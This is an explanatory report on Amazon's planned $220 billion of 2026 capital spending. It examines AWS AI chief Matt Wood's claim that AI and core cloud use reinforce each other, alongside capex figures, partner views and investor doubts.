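# Amazon's $220 billion AI spending plan and Matt Wood's argument for it

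## What the $220 billion buys and who is spending it

Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion in 2026 on buildings, equipment and other long-lived assets, most of it for artificial intelligence and Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud-computing business. AWS runs data centers and rents out computing over the internet, so customers don't need their own machines. The planned spending worries some investors. Matt Wood, AWS's AI chief, told the trade magazine CRN in September 2026 that the company was not investing the money "on a whim." He said that AI use and ordinary cloud use drive each other, and that customer demand is already visible.

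Many of CRN's readers have a stake in Amazon's spending because they are channel partners, companies that resell AWS services or build systems on them for customers. AWS has more than 140,000 partners worldwide (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*).

### AWS inside Amazon

Amazon divides its business into North America, International and AWS. The first two segments cover its online and physical stores and the advertising and subscriptions it sells through them. AWS sells computing, storage, databases and other services to start-ups, large companies, government agencies and academic institutions, according to *SEGMENT INFORMATION*, a note to Amazon's 2025 accounts. In the third quarter of 2026, AWS brought in 23 percent of Amazon's sales ($46.0 billion of $201.9 billion) but earned 63 percent of its operating income ($17.8 billion of $28.1 billion) (Amazon, 2026).

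Core services are AWS's ordinary products: general computing, storage, databases and networking. General computing runs on CPUs, the all-purpose processors found in any computer, and Amazon designs its own, called Graviton. AI work relies on chips that do many simple calculations at once. These are usually graphics processing units (GPUs), mostly from Nvidia, and Amazon's own alternative is Trainium. Customers use these chips for training, which builds an AI model, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. Customers who don't want to manage chips can use Bedrock, the AWS service for running models from many developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Increasingly, the requests come from agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps and often write and run their own code.

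A few financial terms come up often in the argument. A run rate is the latest quarter's revenue multiplied by four, so $46.0 billion in a quarter gives AWS a run rate of $184 billion. If a business is growing fast, its run rate will be lower than its sales over the next twelve months. AI revenue is whatever AWS counts as sales of AI services and AI computing, and the company publishes no full definition. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, put the run rate for AI revenue at more than $25 billion in July, when the run rate for all of AWS was $169 billion. By Amazon's count, about 15 percent of AWS's sales therefore came from AI, which accounts for most of the new spending. Backlog is revenue that customers have contracted for and AWS has not yet delivered. A flywheel, the image Amazon's executives use for their case, is a loop in which growth in each part of a business adds to growth in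 the next, and the last part adds to growth in the first.

### One year's cash, for the whole company

The $220 billion is Amazon's forecast of its "cash capex" for calendar 2026. Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and power equipment. Cash capex is Amazon's own measure, and its quarterly figures match the cash-flow statement's figure for cash paid for property and equipment, minus what Amazon gets back from sales of such assets and from incentives.

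The $220 billion covers a single year, whereas the purchase commitments that AI companies announce, often of similar size, cover several. It also covers all of Amazon, though press reports sometimes attribute it to AWS, as Millward did in October. D'Innocenzio (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, that the total includes spending on robots, semiconductors and satellites. In the original announcement in February, Amazon (2026) likewise described capital expenditures "across Amazon" and named AI, chips, robotics and low-orbit satellites as the opportunities behind them. The robots work in Amazon's warehouses, and the satellites belong to Amazon Leo, an internet service that had nearly 400 of them in orbit by July.

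Amazon has given no figure for how much of the money goes to AWS. On the July earnings call, Jassy said only that the majority would support AI and AWS, according to the transcript in StatementDog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). In October he said that most of it was for AWS, according to the translation in 鲍's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of that quarter's call.

Amazon's 2025 accounts allow a rough estimate of AWS's share of the $220 billion. In the segment note, AWS accounts for $96.5 billion of the $142.4 billion that Amazon added to its property and equipment in 2025, or 68 percent, up from 62 percent in 2024 and 51 percent in 2023. These additions are a broader measure than cash capex, since they include some leased property and equipment that Amazon had received but not yet paid for. Amazon also divides its computers among the segments according to use, so servers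 working for the online store count toward the store. If AWS's share stayed at 68 percent, it would get about $150 billion of the $220 billion. If the rest of Amazon added no more than it did in 2025, roughly $46 billion, AWS would get about $174 billion. Because AWS's share has been rising, the lower figure seems like a minimum.

Cash capex also excludes space that Amazon rents under operating leases. In the first half of 2026, the company took on $13.9 billion of assets under such leases, not all of them for computing, according to Amazon (2026). Purchases of other companies and of stakes in them are also excluded. Amazon reports these on a separate line, and they came to $39.8 billion in the same six months. Cash capex counts equipment when Amazon pays for it, so a server that arrives in June and is paid for in August counts in August. Between January and June, the value of property and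 equipment that Amazon had received but not yet paid for grew by $20.6 billion.

### From $128 billion to $220 billion

Amazon's cash capex was $77.7 billion in 2024. In October 2025, the company expected to spend about $125 billion that year and more in 2026, according to CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* (2025). It ended up spending slightly more than expected in 2025, paying $131.8 billion for property and equipment and receiving $3.5 billion back, for a net $128.3 billion.

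On February 5, 2026, Amazon announced that it planned to spend about $200 billion that year. Jassy raised the figure to about $220 billion on July 30. On October 29 he kept it there and promised "meaningfully more in 2027". The 2026 plan is 71 percent more than Amazon spent in 2025 and nearly three times what it spent in 2024.

Jassy attributed the increase from $200 billion to $220 billion to the higher cost of memory, the chips that hold the data a processor is working on. Asked later in the call about inflation in the supply chain, he added hard drives and solid-state drives. *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) also attributes the extra $20 billion to inflated prices for memory and other data-center components. If price explains the whole increase, Amazon is paying $220 billion for roughly what it had expected to get for $200 billion, and growth over 2025, measured at February's prices,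 is closer to 56 percent than to 71. The July revision is therefore poor evidence of rising demand, even though it came in the same call as news of AWS's fastest growth in 18 quarters. It does show that Amazon would rather pay the higher prices than cut its purchases.

Who bears the extra cost depends on when a customer signed. Jassy told an analyst on the July call that prices in a signed contract hold for its full term, and that Amazon considers its current costs when it prices new contracts. Amazon therefore seems to absorb the difference on capacity that AWS sold before memory prices rose.

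### Spending by quarter

MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) gives cash capex of $43.2 billion for the first quarter, and Brian Olsavsky, the chief financial officer, reported $53.1 billion on the second-quarter call. Both figures match the cash-flow statement in Amazon's releases.

The third-quarter figure takes one more step to calculate, using free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus net purchases of property and equipment. Over the twelve months to September, Amazon reported operating cash flow of $168.3 billion and free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion, so its net spending on property and equipment was $210.7 billion. Subtracting the three earlier quarters ($38.5 billion, $43.2 billion and $53.1 billion) leaves $75.9 billion, the same figure that 鲍 reports from the October call.

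| Quarter | Paid for property and equipment | Received from sales and incentives | Cash capex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 39.5 | 1.1 | 38.5 |
| Q1 2026 | 44.2 | 1.0 | 43.2 |
| Q2 2026 | 54.2 | 1.1 | 53.1 |
| Q3 2026 | | | 75.9 |
| Q4 2026, implied by the forecast | | | about 48 |

*Billions of dollars, rounded.*

The last row is calculated from the forecast. Spending in the first three quarters of 2026 adds up to $172.2 billion, so a total of $220 billion leaves about $48 billion for October to December. That would be more than a third below the summer quarter, and less than Amazon spent in the spring. The drop would be odd because Amazon intends to spend meaningfully more the following year, which means averaging more than $55 billion a quarter.

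One possible explanation is that Amazon owed considerably more for equipment at the start of July than it had in January. If many of those bills fell due in the third quarter, they would have raised spending in that quarter relative to the fourth. The forecast may also be too low. If fourth-quarter spending matched the third quarter's, the year's total would be near $248 billion, too high to be described as "about $220 billion". But Jassy repeated the forecast four weeks into the fourth quarter, when third-quarter spending was already known, so Amazon presumably does expect a dip.

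### What Amazon pays for, and how long before customers do

Jassy (2026) writes in a letter to shareholders that AWS has to buy land, power, buildings, chips, servers and networking gear before it can sell anything. It needs a site with a supply of electricity, then a building with the equipment to power it, then the computers and the networks that join them. Electricity is such a limiting factor that the company measures its capacity in gigawatts (a large nuclear reactor produces about one). It added 3.9 gigawatts in 2025.

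AWS is buying large numbers of Nvidia GPUs and also installing chips that Amazon designed itself. Jassy said in October that AWS was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds. At that pace, it would install about 2.25 million a year. Amazon's own Trainium chips could lower the bill because Amazon doesn't pay another chip designer's profit margin on them. Jassy says in his letter that the second generation of Trainium offers about 30 percent better performance for the price than comparable GPUs, and he predicts that Trainium will save tens of billions of dollars of capex a year once Amazon uses it at scale. Both figures are Amazon's own estimates, and the saving is still a forecast.

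According to Jassy's letter, Amazon typically spends the cash 6 to 24 months before it starts billing customers, depending on the component. On the July call, Jassy said that spending on a data center begins about two years before the first servers can go in. He said Amazon typically buys servers and networking equipment only a few months before putting them to work, and revenue starts almost immediately once they are running in a finished building.

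The two also wear out at very different rates. A data center has a useful life of more than 30 years, and chips, servers and networking gear five or six, so a single building will house five or six successive sets of machines. Companies spread an asset's cost over its useful life in their accounts. If Amazon spent $30 billion on buildings and another $30 billion on servers, the buildings would add at most $1 billion a year to its reported costs and the servers $5 billion to $6 billion, even though it spent the same amount of cash on each.

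This difference affects how much of the $220 billion Amazon could cut if demand weakened. Jassy told investors that the company has a clear view of demand before it orders servers, and that it would not spend the money without that demand. This limits the risk on equipment, but much less so on buildings, where Amazon has to judge in 2026 what customers will want in 2028. Jassy did not say how the total divides between the two, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the plan could still change. Millward reports that by October Amazon had mapped out its capex for the next eight to ten quarters, which takes the plan to about the end of 2028.

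The delay also makes it misleading to compare one year's capex with the same year's sales. Much of the new capacity that AWS sold in 2026 is in buildings Amazon began paying for in 2024 and 2025, when its budgets were far smaller. Jassy expects much of the money AWS is spending in 2026 to bring in revenue only in 2027 and 2028.

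## Matt Wood's argument that AI use and cloud use feed each other

CRN published its interview with Wood on September 28, 2026. *AWS' $220B AI Plan Is Driving A Sales Flywheel Effect* (Haranas, 2026) mixes quotations from Wood with summaries of Wood's views, comments from a channel partner and remarks Jassy made in July. Some of the article's strongest claims are in the summaries rather than in Wood's own words.

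### Wood's words and CRN's summary

Wood's main point was that as customers use more AI, "they actually also use more of our core AWS services." He argued that this generates more data, more applications and more "context" (the information about an organization that an AI system can draw on), which lead to more AI use. He also gave a longer version in which AI use increases the use of agents, agents increase the use of CPUs and core services, and the resulting data leads to more AI use.

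Wood spoke of "very, very evident demand" and said AWS wanted enough capacity for training, inference and running agents. He said AWS was not investing "on a whim." He also said that it has "a direct line of sight into the demands across AI and our core business," which allows it to make a very large investment through 2026.

Haranas writes that the $220 billion is already boosting AWS's sales and winning it new customers, and that Amazon must spend as much as it can now because greater growth will follow. These are Haranas's summaries, not quotations from Wood. The word "flywheel" also appears in the headline and the summaries but in none of the quotations. Wood's quoted remarks are more cautious and fit the timing better, because much of the 2026 money is not due to bring in revenue until later years and so cannot have contributed much to sales by September.

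In the quoted remarks, Wood doesn't estimate how much core spending follows a dollar of AI spending, or how long the effect takes.

### Who Wood is

Wood is chief AI and technology officer at AWS, which created the position in May 2026. GeekWire saw the memo announcing the appointment. Wood reports to Julia White, the chief marketing officer, and the job is to work with customers and AWS's product teams, pass on what customers need, and represent the company at events. White's description of the role did not mention setting the capital budget, and another executive, Peter DeSantis, runs the division responsible for Amazon's AI models and chips. Wood is therefore well informed, but the job includes presenting AWS's case to customers.

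Wood has a doctorate in machine learning and did postdoctoral research at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York, according to Cohesity's speaker biography *Dr. Matt Wood*. It also lists medical school at the University of Nottingham and work on AWS products including Bedrock, SageMaker (for building AI models) and Lambda (for running code without managing a server). Wood became AWS's vice president of AI in September 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and left in 2024, as GeekWire reported at the time.

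Wood then spent 19 months at the professional services firm PwC, where his title was US and global commercial technology and innovation officer (PwC, 2024). According to PwC, he led the development of a platform that companies use to build and run agents. Accounts of his career agree on everything important but differ slightly on the length of his first period at Amazon, which they give as "more than 14 years," "almost 15" or 15.

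### Three claims that can be true or false separately

Wood's argument combines three claims:

1. Added capacity lets AWS sell more.
2. AI use raises the use of core services, which raises AI use again.
3. AWS can see demand directly, so the spending is not a whim.

None of these claims depends on the others. If a few AI developers rented every chip AWS installs and bought almost nothing else, added capacity would bring sales and AWS could see the demand in its contracts, but AI use would not be raising core use. If AI customers did buy more storage and databases, but AWS overestimated how many such customers there would be, AI and core use would feed each other and AWS would still have empty data centers.

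The case for spending $220 billion in one year also depends on a shortage of machines, because the loop between AI and core use is not by itself a reason to build. If AWS had plenty of spare machines, customers could use more of both without AWS adding any. New capacity matters when a customer wants another agent or database and AWS has no machines left to rent out.

The "whim" remark is easier to defend than the rest, but a company can study its customers carefully, plan for years and still build too much. Investors need to know how far ahead AWS can predict demand and how firmly customers have committed themselves. The best evidence is Amazon's contract backlog, which was nearly $500 billion at the end of June.

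### From AI use to agents

Answering one chatbot question takes a model a few seconds, whereas an agent working on a task may call the model hundreds of times. Wood expects agents to run for "hours, days, weeks, years" (Haranas, 2026, *AWS, OpenAI Building AI Agents That Run For Years With ‘Elastic Pricing’*). He foresees many small, specialized agents rather than one that does everything. A company might have one for each employee, customer or transaction, and pay for each only while it is working.

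Wood compares AI systems to websites. The early web had perhaps 10 or 12 very big sites, and building another was daunting. Now anyone can put one up cheaply. In Haranas (2026), *AWS AI Chief On Making AI ‘Cheap And Easy’*, Wood counts "6 or 12" economically valuable uses of AI today and envisions many millions of equally large systems.

AWS wants each additional agent to cost customers very little. Low prices should encourage companies to run more agents, but they also make sales harder to predict. If the price of running an agent fell by 90 percent, customers would need to run ten times as many to spend the same amount. Wood assumes that the number of agents will grow much faster than the price of each one falls, which may well happen but is still a forecast.

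### From agents to CPUs and core services

An invented example shows why agents need ordinary computing. A retailer asks an agent why customers are returning more shoes. An AI model, running on a GPU or a Trainium chip, writes a database query, and a database service runs the query on CPUs. The model reads the result and writes a short program to compare suppliers, which runs on another CPU. Finally, the agent saves a report in storage. The retailer pays for the model, and also for the database, the processor time and the storage. (AWS may count some of that processor time as AI revenue.)

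Agents can use these services much more heavily than people do. A human analyst runs a query, reads the result and decides what to look at next, but Furrier (2026) points out in *AWS CEO Matt Garman reveals the next cloud platform shift* that an agent can split the same job into hundreds or thousands of queries and run them all at once. Here too, bills don't rise in proportion to use. According to Amazon's *2026 AWS re:Invent News Brief* (2026), AWS announced in December that it was adopting the database engine DuckDB to make queries faster and cheaper now that agents are becoming "superusers of data."

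Wood recommends Graviton for running agents because it uses less power and performs better. The power saving helps AWS because electricity limits how many machines it can run. Jassy writes that Graviton offers up to 40 percent better performance for the price than x86 processors, the type that Intel makes, and that 98 percent of the 1,000 largest customers of EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual computers, use it. Both figures are Amazon's own, and Amazon benefits when customers choose a chip it designed. The recommendation also applies only if the agent runs in AWS, although its code could run on CPUs in another company's cloud or in the customer's own building.

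Meta, the owner of Facebook, is the clearest example of a customer buying ordinary processors because of its AI work. Amazon (2026) announced with its first-quarter results that Meta had agreed to deploy tens of millions of Graviton cores for its work on agents. A core is a unit within a CPU that can run a program on its own. Meta wants the cores for the CPU-intensive parts of that work, including code generation and agent tasks with many steps. It was already using Bedrock on a large scale.

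The Meta agreement is good evidence that agents need CPUs, and that at least one large AI company will rent them from AWS. But Meta trains its own models and runs its own data centers, so its needs may be a poor guide to those of an insurer or a hospital. The agreement also doesn't establish that renting the CPUs will lead Meta to buy more AI from AWS.

Smarsh, which helps other companies keep records of their communications for regulators, is closer to an ordinary customer. It has nearly 500 engineers and rebuilt its software development around Bedrock and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Val Henderson, chief executive of the channel partner Caylent, said in Haranas (2026), *AWS $169B Run Rate, ‘Favorable’ $220B Investment And AI Enterprise Vision*, that the change freed $5 million to $10 million worth of engineers' time in the first year and that software took 25 percent less time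 to deliver. Smarsh is a useful example of AI adoption, but these figures don't include its spending on storage, databases or CPUs, so they can't show whether using AI increased its use of core cloud services.

### From core services to data, and back to AI

Agents write code, reports and records of their own actions, and customers have to store much of this data. Agents also make it cheaper to build new applications. Amazon released AWS Emulator in November 2026, and *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* (Goldberg, 2026) reports that thousands of agents wrote every line of its code. But new software doesn't always lead to more cloud use. AWS Emulator imitates AWS on a developer's own computer, so developers can run it without renting a machine.

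Wood expects customers with data in AWS to use more AI there because it is convenient. A customer can turn on a "context layer," a service that makes its information available to agents, and start building an agent around the applications and data it already has in AWS. Wood called this "remarkably compelling" in Haranas (2026), *Why AWS Bests Microsoft And Google For Channel Partners In AI Era*. AWS sells such a service, called AWS Context. Jassy adds in his letter that AI responds faster when it runs near the data it needs.

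This seems like the weakest part of the loop. Data stored in AWS gives a customer a reason to run AI there, but the customer still has to find something useful for the AI to do. Many companies have kept data in AWS for years without using much AI. On the July call, Jassy described demand as a barbell, with the AI labs and their most popular products at one end and early business projects that cut costs or help employees work faster at the other. Companies' existing applications are in the middle, and most of them don't yet use AI on a large scale. Jassy expects the middle to become the largest part of the market.

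The loop would also matter most in the middle, because those companies already have their data and applications in the cloud. If Jassy is right, most of the AI use that this data is supposed to bring hasn't appeared yet. AWS is investing $1 billion in sending engineers to help customers build agents. Randall Hunt, Caylent's chief technology officer, takes that as a sign that companies find it hard to move from a pilot to a system in daily use. At the very least, it means that getting from existing data to AI use takes a good deal of work.

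### The loop in numbers

To state Wood's claim more precisely, suppose one dollar of AI spending brings *a* dollars of core spending, and one dollar of core spending brings *b* dollars of AI spending. Both numbers include only AWS spending that would not otherwise have happened. If a bank pays for its new agents by cutting its database budget, the cut reduces *a*.

Now suppose a company decides to automate its help desk and spends its first dollar on AI. That dollar brings *a* dollars of core spending, which brings *ab* dollars of further AI spending, which brings *a* × *ab* dollars of further core spending, and so on. If *ab* is less than 1, each round is smaller than the one before, and the totals approach a limit:

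AI spending = 1 + *ab* + (*ab*)² + … = 1/(1 − *ab*)

Core spending = *a* + *a*(*ab*) + *a*(*ab*)² + … = *a*/(1 − *ab*)

The table uses invented numbers, *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.25, which make *ab* equal to 0.2.

| Round | AI spending | Core spending |
|---|---|---|
| First | $1.000 | $0.800 |
| Second | $0.200 | $0.160 |
| Third | $0.040 | $0.032 |
| Fourth | $0.008 | $0.006 |
| All later rounds | $0.002 | $0.002 |
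| Total | $1.25 | $1.00 |

With these numbers, the first dollar of AI spending leads to $2.25 of sales for AWS. Most of the additional $1.25 is the 80 cents of core spending that the first dollar brings directly. If core spending brought no AI spending, AWS would still sell $1.80. AI could therefore be very good for AWS's ordinary business even if the "round and round" part of Wood's argument turned out to be weak.

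The loop cannot grow by itself as long as *ab* is below 1. Suppose demand for AI from outside the loop is $10 billion a year. AI spending then settles at $12.5 billion a year. If outside demand rises by 20 percent to $12 billion, AI spending also rises by 20 percent, to $15 billion. The loop makes AWS's sales larger, but it doesn't make them grow faster than outside demand. Similarly, a real flywheel stores the energy someone puts into it and slows down when the pushing stops.

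Sales can grow faster than outside demand for a while if *a* or *b* is rising. Wood is in effect claiming that *a* is rising when he says agents need more CPU time and more database queries than chatbots do. If *a* doubled from 0.8 to 1.6, the first dollar would grow into $1.67 of AI spending and $2.67 of core spending. That would be a large gain for AWS, but sales would stop growing faster than outside demand once *a* stopped rising.

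If *ab* were 1 or more, each round of spending would be at least as large as the last, and spending would keep rising without any new outside demand until customers ran out of money or AWS ran out of machines. With *a* at 0.8, each dollar of core spending would have to bring at least $1.25 of AI spending for *ab* to reach 1. The argument Wood gave CRN requires only that *a* and *b* both be above zero.

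The same arithmetic applies when demand falls. In the invented example, losing a dollar of outside AI demand would eventually cost AWS $1.25 of AI sales and $1.00 of core sales. A stronger loop would therefore make AWS's older business more dependent on the AI boom, which is a risk for investors as well as a benefit. The formulas also leave out time. A company might take a year to turn new data into a new AI system, so AWS could install machines well before the demand for them arrives.

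### How Amazon's version of the argument developed

Amazon's executives have described the online store as a flywheel since the early 2000s. Low prices attracted shoppers, who attracted outside sellers. More sales then spread the cost of warehouses and computers over more orders, so Amazon could lower its prices again. Wood's loop has no step in which growth lowers the cost of each sale. It depends on customers wanting AI and core services together, and AWS has to buy more chips and power to supply more of either. Amazon's success in retail therefore gives little reason to expect the same from AI.

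Jassy had already made parts of Wood's case. In October 2024 he acknowledged that Amazon had to pay for data centers and chips before it could earn anything from them (Fortune, 2024). In July 2025 he said AI customers would come to AWS because they would want their AI near their other applications and data, and AWS had more of both than anyone else (Fortune, 2025).

Jassy's April 2026 letter to shareholders contains both halves of Wood's loop. Jassy says companies choose AWS for AI partly because they want inference near their data and because, as they use more AI, they "consume a lot of additional non-AI services." But he lists these as separate advantages over other cloud companies, while Wood combines them into an argument about total demand. An advantage over competitors can raise AWS's sales without raising total demand, because a customer can move from Microsoft to AWS without using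 more AI.

Wood's phrase "on a whim" also closely follows the letter, in which Jassy writes that Amazon is not investing about $200 billion "on a hunch." GeekWire called that sentence "basically the thesis statement" of the letter, which it read as a request for patience from worried investors. To support the claim, Jassy writes that customers have already committed to a substantial portion of the AWS capacity that the 2026 money will pay for, whereas Wood argues that AI use and cloud use feed each other.

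By the time AWS held re:Invent, its annual conference, in the first week of December, Jassy had promised to spend still more in 2027. Before the conference, AWS chief executive Matt Garman told Furrier, "We think about agents as the customers," and called them "the super users of the cloud today." Garman put more emphasis than Wood had in September on agents driving the use of core services. His claim is about how much agents use, though, and the companies that run them still pay the bills and can turn the agents off.

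In a keynote on December 3, Wood argued that people who succeed with AI grow more confident and attempt more difficult things, and that this ambition turns "almost immediately" into demand for infrastructure, according to Mzekandaba (2026), in *AI is expanding ambition, says AWS tech chief*. He told the audience to "embrace the prototype," because even projects that never go into use teach people something. Asked afterward about the high failure rate of AI pilots, he said that a failed experiment produces information for the next one.

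That may be good advice for customers, but it is mixed news for AWS. A failed pilot uses computing while it runs, so it counts as demand. If the customer shuts it down, it leaves no working application and probably little data that anyone needs. Demand from experiments could therefore look strong for a while without leading to the lasting core spending that Wood's loop requires.

AWS (2026) also advertised the keynote as a look at infrastructure for "unpredictable agentic workloads." In its account of Garman's 2025 keynote, Amazon wrote that AWS expected compelling uses for agents to emerge in 2026 but found the specific ones hard to predict. Neither statement contradicts Wood's "direct line of sight," because a company can know how much capacity its customers have ordered for next year without knowing what they will do with it or how busy the machines will be on a given day. But whether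 customers order again will depend on how useful their applications turn out to be, which AWS can see much less directly.

### The channel partners' case

Justin Copie, who runs the AWS channel partner Innovative Solutions, argued in CRN's September article that people don't realize how scarce computing for AI is. Innovative Solutions can't get enough of it at a reasonable price for everything it would like to do. Copie expects Amazon's new data centers to change this over the next few years, and thinks Amazon is spending now for a return in "two, three, maybe four years" because it knows customers will need the capacity.

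Copie's argument is about capacity and doesn't rely on AI use and cloud use feeding each other. It is also first-hand, since Innovative Solutions is a frustrated buyer as well as a seller. But Copie also wants cheaper computing. If new data centers bring prices down, his company could do more for its customers, while Amazon would earn less from each machine. Amazon's results would then depend on how much more customers bought at the lower price.

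Hunt, of Caylent, made a more financial case in August. Amazon had just raised its forecast by $20 billion, even though its free cash flow over the previous twelve months was minus $7.6 billion. Hunt called this "a company funding demand it already has rather than rationing it." He said that servers earn back their cost in under three years and last five or six, and that customers have signed up for most AI capacity for at least five years. On those figures, each server would earn Amazon good returns for two or three years after covering its cost.

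If the contract lengths are right and the customers can pay, the contracts would greatly reduce the risk that Amazon's servers sit idle. Hunt's reading of the extra $20 billion is less convincing, since Jassy attributed the increase to higher component prices.

Both companies stand to gain if AWS grows. Citing a recent study, Wood told CRN that partners earn $7 for themselves for every $1 of AWS services they sell. Caylent runs more than 500 AI workloads on Bedrock and has a consulting practice devoted to AWS and Anthropic. AWS also gave it five Partner of the Year awards for 2026, according to a notice on Caylent's *The Infrastructure Behind Agentic AI*. Another partner quoted by CRN, Jay Modh of Intuitive.ai, expects large companies to run millions of agents and says the firm's AWS business has grown more than 60 percent in 2026. He also describes himself and his colleagues as early investors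 in OpenAI and Anthropic.

The partners may still be right despite these interests, and they see customers' projects up close. But they don't pay for the data centers. If Amazon builds too many, its shareholders will bear the cost, while partners will be able to buy the spare capacity cheaply.

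## Why some investors doubt the spending

Investors can accept everything Wood says about demand and still dislike the $220 billion plan, because their return also depends on what customers pay, how much computing capacity Amazon's rivals offer, and whether Amazon has enough cash to wait for the revenue.

Cloud companies can be right that demand will grow and still have their investment fail. Suppose they together rent out 100 units of computing a year at $1 each, and their buildings and machines cost $60 a year, leaving a profit of $40. They then double their capacity to 200 units, which doubles their costs to $120. Customers want only 60 percent more computing, so the companies cut the price to 75 cents to compete for business. They rent out 160 units for $120 and make no profit. If customers had wanted all 200 units at the old price, profit would have doubled to $80.

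### Fund managers and an economist

Bank of America surveys fund managers around the world every month. In November 2026, 52 percent of them expected at least one "hyperscaler" (a company with some of the world's largest data centers) to announce a cut in capital spending, or capex, within six months. Only 16 percent wanted companies to increase capex, the lowest share since May 2020. The bank's strategists, led by Michael Hartnett, called this a "pause AI capex" signal, according to *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026), an article on the hedge fund site HedgeCo.Net.

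In the same survey, 38 percent of managers thought companies were overspending on AI, according to Al Bayan's *أكبر خفض لرهانات الصناديق على أسهم التكنولوجيا منذ 20 عاماً* (2026). Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026) reports that the share who saw an AI bubble as the biggest risk to the world economy rose from 23 percent to 34 percent in a month. The second most common worry was whether cloud companies can carry their growing debts.

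The managers were answering a question about AI spending in general, so the survey is weak evidence about Amazon's own plan. Most of them didn't say that companies were overspending. Managers who held more technology shares than their benchmark still outnumbered those who held fewer, although the gap shrank from 37 percentage points to 12, the biggest monthly drop since 2006. Some may also expect companies to cut capital spending for political reasons. EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Cut Technology Overweight to 12% Amid AI Spending Concerns* (2026) cites a Reuters report that linked the retreat from technology shares to fears that data-center construction could slow after the midterm elections.

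Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, warned in an interview for *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that technology companies' debts could make it more expensive for other businesses to raise money, and that a downturn among these companies could spread through the economy. These risks are a good reason to care whether the data centers pay off, but they don't make failure more likely.

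### Amazon's rivals are building too

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, compares the 2026 forecasts of the four biggest spenders:

| Company | Start of 2026 | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more | 175 | 170 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

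*Billions of dollars. Microsoft's first figure is an estimate.*

Amazon accounts for about 30 percent of the October total. By Quiroz-Gutierrez's count, SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, plans to spend up to $88 billion more. Fitzgerald thinks the big four are likely to spend $1 trillion in 2027.

When all these companies build at once, each of them lowers the return on the others' data centers. A customer who can't get a good price from AWS can ask Microsoft or Google, and the more idle machines they have, the better the offer will be. The companies also compete for the same memory chips, which raises the cost of building. But Amazon can't solve the problem by holding back alone, because its rivals' new data centers would still push prices down and Amazon would have less to sell. So each company can have a sensible reason to build even if all of them would earn more by building less.

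Meta is a partial exception because it builds mostly for its own products and rents processors from AWS. Its spending increases competition for chips and power more than for cloud customers.

These companies would also find it hard to stop spending quickly. Alphabet ended September with $924 billion of future purchase commitments, on top of $152 billion of leases that hadn't started and other obligations, according to Fitzgerald. Wheatley (2026), in *Despite cloud boom, Amazon's stock falls on disappointing earnings and revenue miss*, sees Microsoft's $5 billion reduction as one of several signs that spending may be peaking. Fitzgerald attributes the reduction to other companies delivering capacity to Microsoft late. If that's right, it reflects a supply shortage and is little evidence of how much Microsoft wants to spend.

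So far there is little sign of a glut. Alphabet and Microsoft both reported strong cloud growth in October (Miller, 2026, *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*). On the July call, Jassy said Amazon wouldn't have enough capacity to meet demand in 2026, and probably not in 2027 either. The doubters' argument is mainly about what happens after that, when the data centers these companies are now paying for have opened.

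### How Amazon's shares reacted

Amazon's shares fell in February after it announced the $200 billion plan. Investors "hated the idea," according to The Daily Upside's *In CapEx Manifesto, Amazon CEO Defends Billions in AI Investments*, and the price hadn't fully recovered when Jassy published his shareholder letter in April.

Amazon's shares rose in July after the company raised its spending forecast by $20 billion. They gained more than 9 percent in after-hours trading on July 30 (Gerut, 2026, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*) and were up more than 15 percent the next day.

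On October 29, Amazon left the forecast unchanged, and its shares fell about 7 percent after hours, but the loss didn't last. The shares had already dropped 4.3 percent that day, to $243.79, before Amazon published its results, according to 정 (2026), in *아마존, 실적 부진⋯AI 투자 부담에 시간외 주가 7% 급락*. Alphabet's shares were plunging the same day after its own disappointing report. On October 30, Amazon fell as low as $229.36 but recovered to $240.35, according to Jones (2026), in *Amazon.com (NASDAQ:AMZN) Stock Price Breaks Below 200 Day Moving Average*. It ended the day only 1.4 percent lower, while the Nasdaq Composite index lost 2.9 percent. The following Monday, it rose nearly 3 percent, more than making up for Friday's loss, according to International Business Times' *Amazon Stock Rebounds Nearly 3% After Post-Earnings Selloff* (2026).

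Even so, investors were far more pleased in July than in October. The rest of Amazon's results help explain why.

| | July report | October report |
|---|---|---|
| AWS sales growth | 37.6% | 39.3% |
| Total sales growth | 20% | 12% |
| Advertising growth | 26% | 12% |
| Free cash flow, previous 12 months | −$7.6 billion | −$42.4 billion |

AWS was growing faster in October, but investors had come to expect faster growth. Its growth beat the average forecast of 38 percent. Brent Thill, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, wrote that large investors had wanted more than 40 percent, according to MarketWatch's *Amazon's stock drops* (2026). He called the quarter's results "mostly weak."

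Most of the disappointment came from outside AWS. Amazon's total sales and earnings per share were both slightly below analysts' forecasts, and it expected sales of $240 billion to $247 billion in the holiday quarter, when analysts were looking for about $244 billion. Its forecast for operating income was also lower than they had predicted, as noted by Herrera (2026), in *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*. (Operating income for the third quarter itself was better than expected.)

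The contrast with July looked worse than it was because Amazon held Prime Day, its big sale, in the second quarter of 2026 in most large countries, rather than the third, as in 2025. D'Innocenzio reports that without this change, third-quarter sales would have grown by about 16 percent. Advertising growth averaged about 19 percent over the second and third quarters, close to the "high-teens" rate Amazon expects for the fourth. But analysts knew when Prime Day had taken place and still expected advertising to grow 18 percent.

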